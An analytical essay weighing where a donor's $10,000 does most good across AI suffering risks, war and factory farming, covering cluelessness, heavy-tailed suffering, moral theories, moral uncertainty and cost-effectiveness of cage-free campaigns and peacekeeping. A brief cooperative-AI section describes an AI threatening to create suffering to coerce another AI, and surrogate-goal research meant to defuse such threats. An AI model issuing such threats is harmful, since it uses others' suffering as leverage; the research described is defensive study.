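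In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that to prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect better consequences overall. The second is that we have no such reason if we understand the consequences too vaguely. The third is that our understanding is that vague for every pair of actions. He concludes that impartial concern for everyone gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other. We can still value honesty or compassion for their own sake, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

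A common objection is that effects we can't foresee should cancel out, so perhaps we should count them as zero. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad doesn't show that they balance exactly. Each new consideration we discover should change what we expect of those we haven't discovered.

Critics also point out that ordinary decisions have unforeseeable effects, yet nobody doubts that a doctor has reason to treat a patient. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement when, like the doctor, we understand how something works and have succeeded in similar cases. People trying to improve the whole future lack both advantages, and they have often discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

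This is a strong argument against confidence in long-term projects, but its conclusion that we can compare nothing seems to go too far. It depends on counting every estimate that isn't clearly unreasonable, so a single unusual estimate can prevent a comparison that all the others support. The donor also had to choose somewhat arbitrary numbers for welfare ranges and pain weights. If any arbitrariness in a comparison made it worthless, she couldn't rank many present harms either.

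A competition for critiques of the argument attracted 76 essays in August 2026. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that we can still reject some options despite our unawareness. Suppose there are two reasonable estimates of the future. Project A averts 10 units of suffering under one estimate and adds 10 under the other, while project B does the reverse. Project C adds 1 unit under both. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would add no suffering on average under either estimate, so it is better than C. One of the judges, Jesse Clifton, liked the argument but noted that an option can be the best under one estimate and terrible under another. Thornley's method can exclude C, but it gives only weak reasons for choosing A or B.

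Magnus Vinding argued that preferences can come in degrees. One formula he considered takes the ranges of two projects' possible effects and divides the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. If the AI project's range runs from adding 900 units of suffering to averting 1,100, and the farming project's from adding 1,000 to averting 1,000, the result is 100 / 2,000, or 0.05 in favour of AI. If the top of the AI range is 800, the result is about −0.03, which favours farming. Clifton doubted that anyone could set the ranges precisely enough to use this method.

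Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges hadn't changed their minds significantly and didn't award the top prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this wasn't an independent test of his argument.

Cluelessness would favour reducing present harms if the donor could set aside the effects she is clueless about and decide on the rest, an approach known as bracketing. A hen is clearly better off out of a cage, so the donor would have a reason to help the hen even though the distant effects of releasing it are unknown. An AI project whose main benefits lie in the distant future might have no effects left to count. DiGiovanni, who explored a version of this approach in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), agrees that someone who accepts bracketing should arguably prioritise near-term causes.

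But it isn't clear whose interests the donor can set aside. The other essay that shared second place defended choosing an action if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone, ignoring people for whom we can't tell whether it is better or worse. DiGiovanni found this promising but doubted that it would settle real choices. Even a donation to prevent malaria probably benefits some people in the far future and harms others, and we can't say which effect is larger. Counting those people individually brings back the original problem.

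### Do the worst futures contain most of the suffering?

Some people who think they can make predictions about the future argue for concentrating on its worst possibilities. If future suffering has a heavy-tailed distribution, as wars do, a few terrible outcomes could account for most of the expected total. Economists have made a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that uncertainty about the underlying structure of a problem makes the tails heavier, even after we learn from data. The possibility of catastrophe can then matter more than how future costs are discounted, which usually has a large influence on such calculations.

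Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, is not fully convinced that this applies to future suffering. One test is whether the worst 1% of futures contain more than half of the expected suffering. If total suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value, it will roughly follow a lognormal distribution. How concentrated it is then depends on σ, the standard deviation of its logarithm. The table includes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all futures contain the same amount of suffering and close to 1 when a few contain nearly all of it.

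| σ | Suffering one standard deviation above the median | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times the median | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.97 | 75% |

Nobody knows the right value of σ. Baumann leaves out factors we can't influence, such as the size of the universe, and looks at how much suffering we should expect from a given state of civilisation. He isn't sure that this amount varies by more than a factor of about a million. But σ also depends on what share of futures that range covers. If it covers the middle 95%, σ is about 3.5, and the worst 1% of futures contain nearly 90% of the expected suffering. If it covers the middle 99.99%, σ is about 1.8, and the worst 1% contain less than 30%.

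Baumann also points out that police spend a lot on murder without ignoring theft, and that governments prepare for severe earthquakes but not for one that kills half the population. He adds that factory farming may not dominate present human-caused suffering as clearly as people think, since fishing and insect farming involve so many animals. These comparisons are fairly weak evidence about the future. Governments may neglect extreme disasters out of short-sightedness, not because the expected harm is small. He concludes only that a significant share of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

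Even if the worst 1% of futures contained most of the suffering, they might have little in common. Vinding illustrates this with word frequencies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. In one large collection of American English, 135 words, a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. Preventing 135 different kinds of catastrophe would still require a broad programme. The worst kinds might also be missing from today's lists, so Vinding gives considerable weight to work that could help with many kinds of catastrophe. Concentrating on a single AI scenario requires evidence that the scenario is important and that a donor can change it, and a heavy tail is not evidence of either.

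People who argue for focusing on worst cases also tend to consider only the suffering that humanity might cause. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, Vinding points out that humans might also prevent suffering caused by alien civilisations. He compares humanity to a person chosen at random, who probably adds to animal suffering by eating meat but might greatly reduce it through their work. If human civilisation turned out to be unusually compassionate, its absence from space could lead to more suffering.

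Vinding cites an estimate by Lukas Finnveden that rests on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for giving more weight to theories on which more observers exist. On that estimate, other civilisations would occupy 95% of the space humanity could reach by the time humans arrived, and would eventually take about 70% of the rest if humans stayed away. In Gloor's example, preventing a human catastrophe in that remaining space would therefore leave most of it to others. If they caused as much suffering there as humans would have, the break-even point for a cut of one percentage point would rise from 11 to about 37. If they caused more than about 1.4 times as much, keeping humans on Earth would increase total suffering. Vinding therefore thinks it is safer to improve human values and cooperation than to try to promote or prevent space settlement, since this would make humans less likely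 to cause suffering and more likely to prevent it elsewhere.

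## How much does the ranking depend on moral views?

Two donors could agree on every probability and every count of victims and still support different causes. If only one of them thinks many happy lives can make up for a miserable one, they will disagree about which futures are worth having, and so about what to prevent.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. An upside-focused view gives most weight to bringing about very good futures, such as a galaxy full of happy people. These labels depend on facts as well as values. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will often be upside-focused, but could become downside-focused after concluding that very good futures are almost impossible to bring about. Gloor guesses that if humanity settles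 space, a future with nearly as much happiness as possible is about 40 times less likely than one with a lot less.

He also estimates that, to count as downside-focused, a view must give preventing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much weight as creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, the priority depends on other details of the view.

An invented example shows why the weight of extreme suffering relative to happiness might need to be so high. Suppose humanity could fill a galaxy with minds. One project raises the chance that these minds exist and are happy by one in a million. Another lowers the chance that 1% of them suffer extremely by the same amount. The first project affects 100 times as many minds, so the two are equally good if extreme suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness. If only 0.1% would suffer, it has to count 1,000 times as much.

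Choosing a ratio for weighing suffering against happiness is hard because probably nobody has felt either extreme. Many people find the worst pain they can imagine much stronger than the greatest pleasure. That might only reflect how we evolved. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food, so natural selection would have favored limits on pleasure. Future technology might remove those limits. But some people think ending agony would still be more urgent than creating happiness, however intense the happiness became.

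### The order under six views

The table assumes that chickens have the published median welfare range, that the donor accepts expected values, and that she thinks research could slightly change how likely the best and worst AI futures are. If she rejects the last two assumptions, AI ranks lower in most rows.

| View | What matters | Likely order |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Total happiness minus total suffering | AI, war, farming |
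| Negative utilitarianism | Total suffering only | AI, farming, war |
| Lexical threshold view | Extreme suffering, which no amount of happiness can outweigh | AI, then probably farming |
| Prioritarianism | Everyone's welfare, with extra weight for the worst off | AI, farming, war |
| The asymmetry | New bad lives count against an outcome, but new good lives don't count for it | AI, farming, war |
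| Rights-based views | What people do to individuals, and what they owe them | War and farming, then AI |

A classical utilitarian worries about extinction as well as suffering. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) describes the usual argument that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) uses a figure of 10^16 future people. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

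Counting the loss of future lives can put war ahead of farming. Farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and pigs together have about as much capacity for suffering as 30 billion people, so a century of farming is equivalent to about 38 billion human lives of 80 years. If those lives were as bad as future lives would be good, a war with about a four in a million chance of causing extinction would do as much expected harm as the century of farming.

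A negative utilitarian doesn't count the 10^16 happy lives, so AI stays first only because of s-risks, and war falls behind farming again. Mogensen (2023) writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that few contemporary philosophers take this view seriously. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several academics who have held it or something similar, including Clark Wolf and J. W. N. Watkins. Related views seem to be more common than the pure version.

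On a lexical threshold view, the donor first compares only the suffering beyond some level of intensity, so a chicken's welfare range determines whether its pain counts at all. Suppose the threshold is 90% of the worst pain a human can feel. By the published figures, there is less than a 5% chance that a chicken can suffer that much. If the chance is 4%, the billion hours that chickens spend in excruciating pain each year count as 40 million in expectation. If everyone killed by organised violence in 2025 had spent a full day in such pain, the total would be 6 million hours. Torture and injuries in war would have to add more than 34 million hours to change the order.

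Such a view avoids the conclusion that enough mild pleasure could justify torture. But it means that one person just beyond the threshold matters more than a billion just short of it. And since almost any action has a tiny chance of causing extreme suffering, a strict version would judge almost every action by that chance alone.

Prioritarians give more weight to helping those who are worse off. If a chicken's welfare range is a third of a human's, a chicken halfway to its worst state is a third as far below zero as a person halfway to hers. If priority grew in proportion to that distance, relief for the person would count three times as much as equal relief for the chicken, and farming's lead over war would shrink from nearly seventyfold to just over twentyfold. Gloor expects most versions of prioritarianism to be downside-focused, because the worst-off beings in any large future would probably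 be in misery.

The easiest way to explain the asymmetry is that a person we create has a complaint against us if their life is terrible, but nobody can complain that we failed to create them. This counts heavily against farming because farmers breed tens of billions of chickens a year into bad lives, whereas most victims of war would have existed anyway.

Mogensen explains why accepting the asymmetry doesn't commit someone to welcoming extinction. Some philosophers have inferred that it does, since some future lives will surely be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. Suppose there is one person, whose welfare is 5. By the asymmetry, adding a second person with a welfare of 1 makes things neither better nor worse. A world where both have 4 is better than one where they have 5 and 1, because the total is higher and they are equal. So it can't be worse than the original world, even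 though the first person has lost 1. Adding a good life can therefore offset a loss without counting as a gain. By the same reasoning, many good lives might offset a few bad ones. Mogensen adds that new lives could also cancel out good effects, so someone who accepts the asymmetry may find it hard to show that human survival is better than extinction.

The asymmetry is still disputed. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends it against two arguments by the philosopher Jeff McMahan.

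It also doesn't make the distant future unimportant. On one theory Thomas develops, the present generation shouldn't make any sacrifice just to create more happy people. But suppose each of the 8 billion people alive could give up 1 unit of welfare so that 10 billion future people had lives at 5 instead of −5. Present welfare would fall by 8 billion units and future welfare would rise by 100 billion, so they should make the sacrifice, even if the people with the better lives were not the same people who would have had the worse ones. Thomas concludes that a great many views of this kind would support making bad future lives fewer and less bad.

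### Duties to individuals

Rights-based views can put present harms first without comparing totals. Someone who buys eggs from caged hens helps to pay for the cages, and a government that sells weapons may share responsibility for how the buyer uses them. Many people think the duty to stop harming others is stricter than the duty to help them. But that stricter duty gives the donor a reason to stop buying the eggs, which she can do however she spends her $10,000. It supports giving the money to the hen campaign only if she also has a duty to make up for past harm or to stop other people from causing the same harm.

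Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* develops a different argument for helping people who are alive now. It starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is getting painful electric shocks during the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his, and the viewers can't add their complaints together.

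On this view, the same reasoning applies to risks. Suppose we can remove either Amy's 50% chance of dying or a 1% chance of dying for each of 200 other people. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average, while helping Amy would prevent half a death, but Amy has by far the strongest individual claim. People at risk from malaria are in a position like Amy's, so the donor should give to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets, before funding research on extinction. Any particular future person has an even weaker claim, because that exact person is so unlikely ever to exist.

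Rethink Priorities concedes that AI research would come first if extinction were likely enough within the lifetimes of people alive today and research could reduce that risk enough. S-risks are also harder to dismiss, because reducing someone's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% might matter more than reducing someone else's chance of dying now from 20% to 10%. But according to the essay, the probabilities of s-risks are probably too low to justify letting a child die.

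The argument supports helping victims of war in much the same way that it supports helping victims of malaria. Its implications for farming are less clear, because a hen can't object and someone would have to object for her.

Critics think it gives identifiable people too much weight. Suppose one missile will certainly kill Bob, and another will kill 1,000 people somewhere among the world's cities, but nobody knows which people. If we can stop only one missile, it seems absurd to save Bob just because each of the others faces a small risk. Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority, can make the same argument about victims of AI, who would suffer just as much even if nobody could have named them in advance. An AI catastrophe would also be a harm that some people had inflicted on others, and the companies building AI may already be imposing that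 risk.

Longtermists also deny that their case needs tiny probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to a critic, argues that we could reasonably give a 5% or 10% chance to some development that secures humanity's long-term survival. That is a good answer to someone who thinks humanity is doomed, but even if humanity does have a long future, a donor's chance of improving it could still be minute.

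These arguments show that a larger total doesn't automatically create a stronger duty. But the missile case is a good reason not to ignore victims whose identities are unknown.

### Is it wrong to risk extreme suffering?

In his 2025 analysis, Knutsson draws on the ethics of risk, which is about when we may expose others to danger. Imposing a risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the people at risk haven't consented, or if someone else gets the benefit, especially if that person also makes the decision. Knutsson finds it especially hard to justify imposing a risk of great harm for a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may drive a little faster than is safe to get a badly injured person to hospital, but we may not endanger pedestrians in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

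Settling space to create vast numbers of happy beings might also create some who suffer terribly, and future beings can't consent to that risk. Knutsson adds that the good and bad futures would probably contain different individuals, so the victims in a bad future would never have had a chance at the happiness that was supposed to justify the risk. He is even more doubtful about risking suffering for something like the flourishing of civilisation, which he compares to sacrificing innocent people for national glory.

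He concludes that we should treat deaths from extinction like any other mass death. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million, but he sees no separate loss in the species ending. People may try to prevent extinction or create a happy future, but they should generally choose methods that don't increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

He recommends improving people morally, through education or perhaps biological enhancement, for example by making them less cruel and vengeful and more compassionate, fair and cautious. He also values contentment, because contented people may feel less need to create ever more beings and pleasure. He advises helping victims of war, including by strengthening their defences, which might make future attacks less rewarding.

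Knutsson's principles also seem to count against ordinary parenthood, because a child can't consent to being born and might suffer terribly, and he mentions a new happy life as a possible pure benefit. He could answer that the child who faces the risk may also enjoy the good life, unlike the victims in a bad future. But of the children born next year, some will be miserable and others happy, and parents as a group can't have the happy ones without risking the others. If that is acceptable, it is less obvious why settling space must be wrong, although the possible harm there is far greater.

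Pure benefits may also be rare. Knutsson points out that even entertainment can relieve boredom. A future civilisation might cure diseases and rescue wild animals, so its benefits wouldn't be pure either. The principle works best against people who would accept extreme suffering only to add happiness.

The principle seems to condemn factory farming more clearly than AI. The hens' suffering is nearly certain, they haven't consented, and the people who choose to buy the eggs are also the ones who enjoy them. Knutsson still rejects the objection that it is wrong to concentrate on s-risks while others need help now, though he also wants significant resources to go to current suffering.

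His practical proposals are sensible, but their effects are uncertain. Strengthening a country's defences might deter an attack, but it might also prolong a war or start an arms race. Compassion for one side's victims can also increase the desire for revenge, so it would have to extend to both sides.

### Extinction and option value

Preventing extinction can look doubtful on a downside-focused view because humans can't cause astronomical suffering in space if they never get there. If humans survive, they might also prevent suffering there, but Gloor considers that less important because the universe appears to be empty.

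This worry applies mostly to nuclear war and pandemics. An AI that killed everyone might settle space itself, so preventing extinction by AI can also prevent suffering.

Even a terrible war or pandemic might only delay the settlement of space. Gloor guesses that survivors would have an 80% to 93% chance of rebuilding and eventually reaching other planets. If the chance is 87%, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected future suffering only if a rebuilt civilisation would cause more than about 1.15 times (1 ÷ 0.87) as much suffering as ours would. The threshold is 1.25 times if the chance is 80%, and about 1.08 times if it is 93%. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably be worse than ours, perhaps because of harsher values or more conflict. He still leans slightly towards thinking that preventing such catastrophes increases suffering on balance, though he has little confidence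 in this.

Critics have long objected that negative utilitarianism would favour extinction. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. (Ninian) Smart imagined a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly, and argued that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of using it. Mogensen notes a gap in this argument, because a weapon that killed only humans would leave other animals suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarians face a similar problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, total wellbeing would go up. This is a fair reply to a classical utilitarian, but it doesn't make either conclusion acceptable. Someone who believes people have a right not to be killed can reject both.

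Downside-focused writers such as Gloor also say that nobody should try to increase the risk of extinction. Most people want humanity to survive, and Gloor thinks morality includes respecting their goals as well as caring about suffering. Based on the numbers above, an attempt would probably fail to end civilisation for good, so its main result could be billions of deaths followed by a crueller world. It would also destroy any trust between people who want to reduce suffering and everyone else.

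Some writers think even a donor with strong doubts about the future should prioritize preventing extinction, because it keeps options open. If our descendants conclude that settling space would be wrong, they can stay at home. Gloor answers that this protects us only in futures where thoughtful and compassionate people are in charge, which need the least protection. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a future, with 10 units of suffering, and a 70% chance that nobody is really in control, with 100 units. The expected total is 73 units. If the thoughtful people used their option to avoid all 10 units, the expected total would fall by only 3.

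Option value still has some value, because future people will know more and may discover that preventing suffering elsewhere matters more than we now think. Gloor accepts that this raises the value of survival, but doesn't think it makes survival a top priority for someone who gives upside-focused views only a small chance of being right.

Classical utilitarians can also be unsure whether the future will be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that if we are ignorant enough about this, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

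### Choosing when unsure

Suppose the donor is unsure which moral view is right. She gives a 45% chance to an upside-focused view, 35% to a downside-focused view and 20% to a rights-based one. She is choosing between three projects, and each view scores them on its own scale. All the numbers are invented.

| Project | Upside-focused (45%) | Downside-focused (35%) | Rights-based (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
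| Help civilisation recover after a collapse | 1,000 | −50 | 1 |
| Prevent AI's worst failures | 600 | 100 | 2 |
| Get hens out of cages | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The simplest method is to multiply each score by the probability of the view and add up the results. Recovery then gets about 433, AI 305 and the hens 4. But recovery ranks first mainly because the upside-focused scale has the largest numbers, and it isn't clear that a point on one scale equals a point on another. If she multiplied all the rights-based scores by 1,000, the hens would easily rank first, although the rights-based view itself would be the same. Gloor gives this method limited weight because it predictably favours the view on which the most is at stake, usually an upside-focused one.

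She could instead rescale the scores so that each view's highest-ranked project gets 1 and its lowest-ranked gets 0. AI then gets 0.64, recovery 0.45 and the hens 0.33. AI comes first because it is the top project on one view and a good second choice on another. Variance voting, a more refined method, adjusts for how widely each view's scores are spread and gives the same order here.

Another approach is a moral parliament. The donor imagines 100 delegates, 45 for the upside-focused view, 35 for the downside-focused one and 20 for the rights-based one. If they vote without bargaining, AI beats recovery by 55 to 45 and the hens by 80 to 20. But the rights-based delegates barely care which of the other two projects wins, so they could offer their votes to whichever side agreed to spend some of the money on hens. A parliament may therefore divide the money where the other methods would choose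 a single winner. The outcome depends on the bargaining rules, and there is no obvious way to choose them.

Even a donor who is certain of her own view has reason to consider other people's. Gloor suggests giving extra weight to projects that people with other widely held views also support, and less to projects they oppose. Suppose a future civilisation would be happy except for 1% of its members, who would suffer terribly. A strictly downside-focused donor could prevent that suffering by stopping the civilisation from arising, but almost everyone else would oppose her. Many of them would be willing to work with her if she instead looked for a way to help the 1% without affecting the rest.

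## How should money and work be divided?

After settling on a moral view, the donor still needs to know what her $10,000 will achieve. Researchers have estimated how many hens a dollar moves out of cages and simulated how many lives peacekeeping could save, but nobody has measured the effect of research on AI s-risks.

### Hens per dollar

Campaigners ask a food company to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. If it refuses, they may protest, run adverts against it or criticise it on social media. The campaigns are fairly cheap, and one promise can change a large company's whole supply chain. About 90% of companies keep their cage-free promises, according to 80,000 Hours.

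The most cautious estimate comes from a charity that runs such campaigns. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL’s corporate cage-free campaigns* finds that each dollar it spent on them from 2015 to 2024 spared about two hens from cages. The formula is

hens spared per dollar = (hens covered by promises × share fulfilled × the charity's share of the credit) ÷ (cost of winning promises + cost of enforcing them)

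Suppose companies have promised to move 10 million hens and have moved 70% of them, and the charity claims half the credit because other groups campaigned too. That gives it credit for 3.5 million hens, or two per dollar if the work cost $1.75 million. These inputs are invented because The Humane League hasn't published the real ones, saying that reviewers who saw the data drew wrong conclusions from single years. Unfortunately, this means outsiders can't check a figure that the charity has an interest in.

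The figure is probably too low, though. Some companies report only when they have finished removing cages, so their hens count as zero until then. The formula also counts each hen once, however long the barn stays cage-free. If a barn goes cage-free ten years earlier than it otherwise would have, about ten flocks benefit.

Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* allows for this and estimates 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. It gives equal weight to two estimates. The first comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities and credited The Humane League's cage-free work with 11 hens per dollar in 2025 (range 2 to 44). The second starts with The Humane League's own figure of two hens per dollar. The paper multiplies this by 6 to 15 to account for the years by which campaigns bring the change forward, then cuts the result by 70% because new money probably achieves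 less than past money did, giving 3.6 to 9.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of animal charities, objected that the other estimate is also an average of past spending, so it needs a discount too. The objection seems right. That estimate had a mean of 14, and halving it would lower the combined figure from 10 to between 6 and 7. Rethink Priorities agreed that the effect of the next dollar is what matters, but had found only averages.

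Older estimates are mostly higher. Rethink Priorities' 2019 report *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, by Saulius Šimčikas, covers past campaigns. Pelos (2022) treated the bottom of that range as a likely minimum in *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* In a comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, Šimčikas later estimated 65 chicken-years per dollar for 2019–2020, based on an analysis he couldn't publish. In 2024, *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* reduced earlier figures to a fifth of their original size.

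| Estimate | Spending covered | Result per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | The Humane League's cage-free work, adjusted towards new money | 10 hens (3.6–29) |
| Animal Charity Evaluators, 2025 | The Humane League's cage-free work in 2025 | 11 hens (2–44) |
| The Humane League, 2025 | Its own campaigns, 2015–2024 | 2 hens, each counted once |
| Grilo, 2024 (older) | Corporate campaigns | 10.8 chicken-years for cage-free work, 3.0 for broilers |
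| Šimčikas, unpublished (older) | Reforms in 2019–2020 | 65 chicken-years |
| Šimčikas, 2019 (older) | Past corporate campaigns | 9–120 chicken-years |

The decline is plausible. Šimčikas thought campaigns in 2016–2018 had been about 2.5 times as effective as those that followed. The Humane League says that in some countries the most willing companies have already made progress, leaving the most stubborn ones.

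At ten hens per dollar, the donor's gift would move 100,000 hens to aviaries. An aviary spares each hen about 5,500 weighted hours of pain over her laying life. A dollar therefore prevents about 55,000 weighted hours, or 18,000 after adjusting for the median welfare range. If welfare ranges follow neuron counts, the adjusted figure is about 130 hours.

Work to help animals can also do harm. Welfare labels may persuade shoppers that ordinary meat is produced more humanely than it is. Anima International, a campaigning group, ended its campaign against live carp sales in Poland because shoppers might have bought salmon instead. Salmon eat other fish, so the number of farmed fish could have risen.

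### What peacekeeping buys

Some of the best evidence on preventing war concerns UN peacekeepers. In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) estimated how missions affect the outbreak, escalation, length and return of civil wars, then simulated other policies for 2001 to 2013. Their model implies that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two thirds less major conflict than with no missions, and 150,000 lives would have been saved, at about $1.3 million per life.

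To compare this with hens, suppose peacekeeping reduces displacement in the same proportion as deaths. About 480 people were displaced for every person killed in 2025, so saving one life would also prevent 480 years of displacement. At 5,840 weighted hours a year, that is 2.8 million weighted hours, or about two per dollar. The hen campaign prevents thousands of times as many per dollar at the median welfare range, and about 60 times as many using neuron counts. A donor who trusts neuron counts could therefore think that war causes more suffering than chicken farming and still prevent more suffering by helping hens.

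This comparison leaves out the value of the lives saved. Governments pay for peacekeeping, so a private donor would more likely fund mediation or lobbying. Lobbying might redirect government money as cheaply as campaigners redirect company money, but there is no comparable estimate for mediation or lobbying. The simulation also can't cover the wars that would hurt the most people. Peacekeepers are unlikely to be sent to a war between the United States and China, because both are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto any mission.

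### What research on AI s-risks has produced

Much of this research is in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems could avoid destructive conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation work on it. DiGiovanni lists several results, most of them theoretical.

Some researchers study programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. Both players then cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would betray them. Two AIs could reach a deal this way without trusting each other, as long as each could be sure it was reading the code the other would run.

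Another idea, the surrogate goal, is meant to make threats harmless. In the earlier example, A threatened to create suffering because B cared about preventing it. Suppose B's designers also make it dislike something harmless, such as platinum spheres of a certain size, and take threats to make them as seriously as threats to create suffering. A can now threaten to make spheres instead. If the threat fails and A carries it out, A makes the spheres and nobody gets hurt.

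The balance has to be exact. If B minds the spheres less than the suffering, A will go back to threatening suffering, and if B gives in more easily than before, it will attract more threats. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a way of handing decisions to AI systems that leaves every side at least as well off as it would otherwise be.

There is less to report on spite and near misses. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) modelled when evolution favours agents that want others to do well or badly. DiGiovanni considers research into designs that reduce near misses one of the more robust options, but no one has tested these ideas on anything like a superintelligence.

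A paper on bargaining will prevent suffering only if a developer uses it, the AI keeps the design as it grows more capable, and a conflict arises that would otherwise have ended badly. No s-risk has ever occurred, so researchers cannot compare failure rates before and after the work. They could test earlier steps, such as whether a language model trained with a surrogate goal responds to threats as intended. A good result would make the approach more credible, but it would not show how much suffering the approach prevents.

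AI research could still be the better use of money even if its effect were far too small to observe. In the invented catastrophe, 10^15 digital minds suffer for a hundred years. If they are in hurtful pain for 16 hours a day, and there is a 2.5% chance that they can feel it, then spending $10,000 on AI research would match the hen campaign if it cut the probability of the catastrophe by about one in 80 billion. No study could detect a reduction that small, or rule out an equally small increase.

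### Money and staff

Most of these figures are rough estimates from 80,000 Hours. The peacekeeping row shows how much governments spend on a single method of reducing war.

| Field | Money per year | People |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals, philanthropy | About $290 million | 1,750–2,000 |
| Farmed animals, with relevant private research | About $410 million | About 3,000 |
| Farmed insects alone | No figure | About 10 |
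| Farmed shrimp alone | No figure | 20–30 |
| Nuclear war, philanthropy | Similar to farmed animals | No figure |
| UN peacekeeping | About $5.4 billion (2025–26) | More than 50,000 soldiers and police in 2025 |
| All risks from AI, philanthropy | Similar to farmed animals | No figure |
| S-risks, worked on by name | No published total | Fewer than 50 |

Philanthropists spend around $70 billion a year on global development and $60 billion on climate change, so every field in the table that relies on donors is small by comparison. The private figure for animals excludes most of the 55,000 people at companies that make meat substitutes, because they mainly work on getting products into shops.

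Shrimp are especially neglected within animal work. Farms hold 230 billion of them at any time, or about 9 billion for each person working on their welfare. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of farmed animal welfare, appears to have ruled out work on invertebrates because its donors decided against it. A small donor to shrimp welfare is therefore less likely to fund work that a large funder would have covered anyway.

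The s-risk field is smaller still. If its 50 people cost $200,000 each (an invented figure), it spends $10 million a year, and a $10,000 gift increases that by 0.1%. The same gift increases philanthropy for farmed animals by about 0.003%. A small field is promising only if it has useful work to fund. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities in s-risks than in its top priorities, and advises people to understand the area well before attempting anything large.

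### How AI timelines affect work on farms

A promise that a company makes today may take effect in five years and spare hens for many years after that. Its value therefore depends on how long farming stays roughly as it is. Suppose a campaign ends cages in a barn five years from now, and without it they would have lasted another fifteen. Each hen's place in the barn gains fifteen better years. Now let h be the yearly chance that advanced AI makes the promise irrelevant, because cages are obsolete or because there are no farmers left. The expected gain in years is

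(e^(−5h) − e^(−20h)) / h

The gain falls from 15 to 10.4 at 3% a year, and to 4.7, less than a third, at 10%. A measure that starts after one year and lasts five years keeps about 70% of its value at 10%. Short timelines therefore favour enforcing promises that are due soon over winning new ones with distant deadlines.

Animal advocates began to argue about this seriously in 2025. Vaintrob and West, in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), suggested giving less weight to plans that pay off only after AI has transformed the world. A related disagreement arose over The Humane League's estimate of how many hens it helps per dollar. The charity says hens have almost no chance of leaving cages without advocacy. Grilo replied that technology might still end chicken farming one day, in which case the benefit would last only until then. The Humane League answered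 that people who hold this view can multiply its figure by the number of years they expect the benefit to last. At two hens per dollar, five years would give ten hen-years per dollar, and fifty years would give a hundred.

80,000 Hours is more hopeful about AI. It says AI systems that automate research would probably produce substitutes that match meat on price and taste within this century. So it recommends preparing for them now, for example by preventing an EU ban on cultivated meat or making sure cultivated meat can meet religious dietary rules.

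But new technology could also make ordinary meat cheaper and let farmers crowd animals more closely. Even a good substitute would require a lot of construction. People eat about a million tonnes of meat a day, and by one estimate a cultivated meat plant would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce less than 0.01% of the world's supply. Replacing all meat would take more than 10,000 such plants, which at $200 million each would cost more than $2 trillion. Farming might therefore last for some time after AI had transformed everything else, and campaigns would keep more of their value than the formula suggests.

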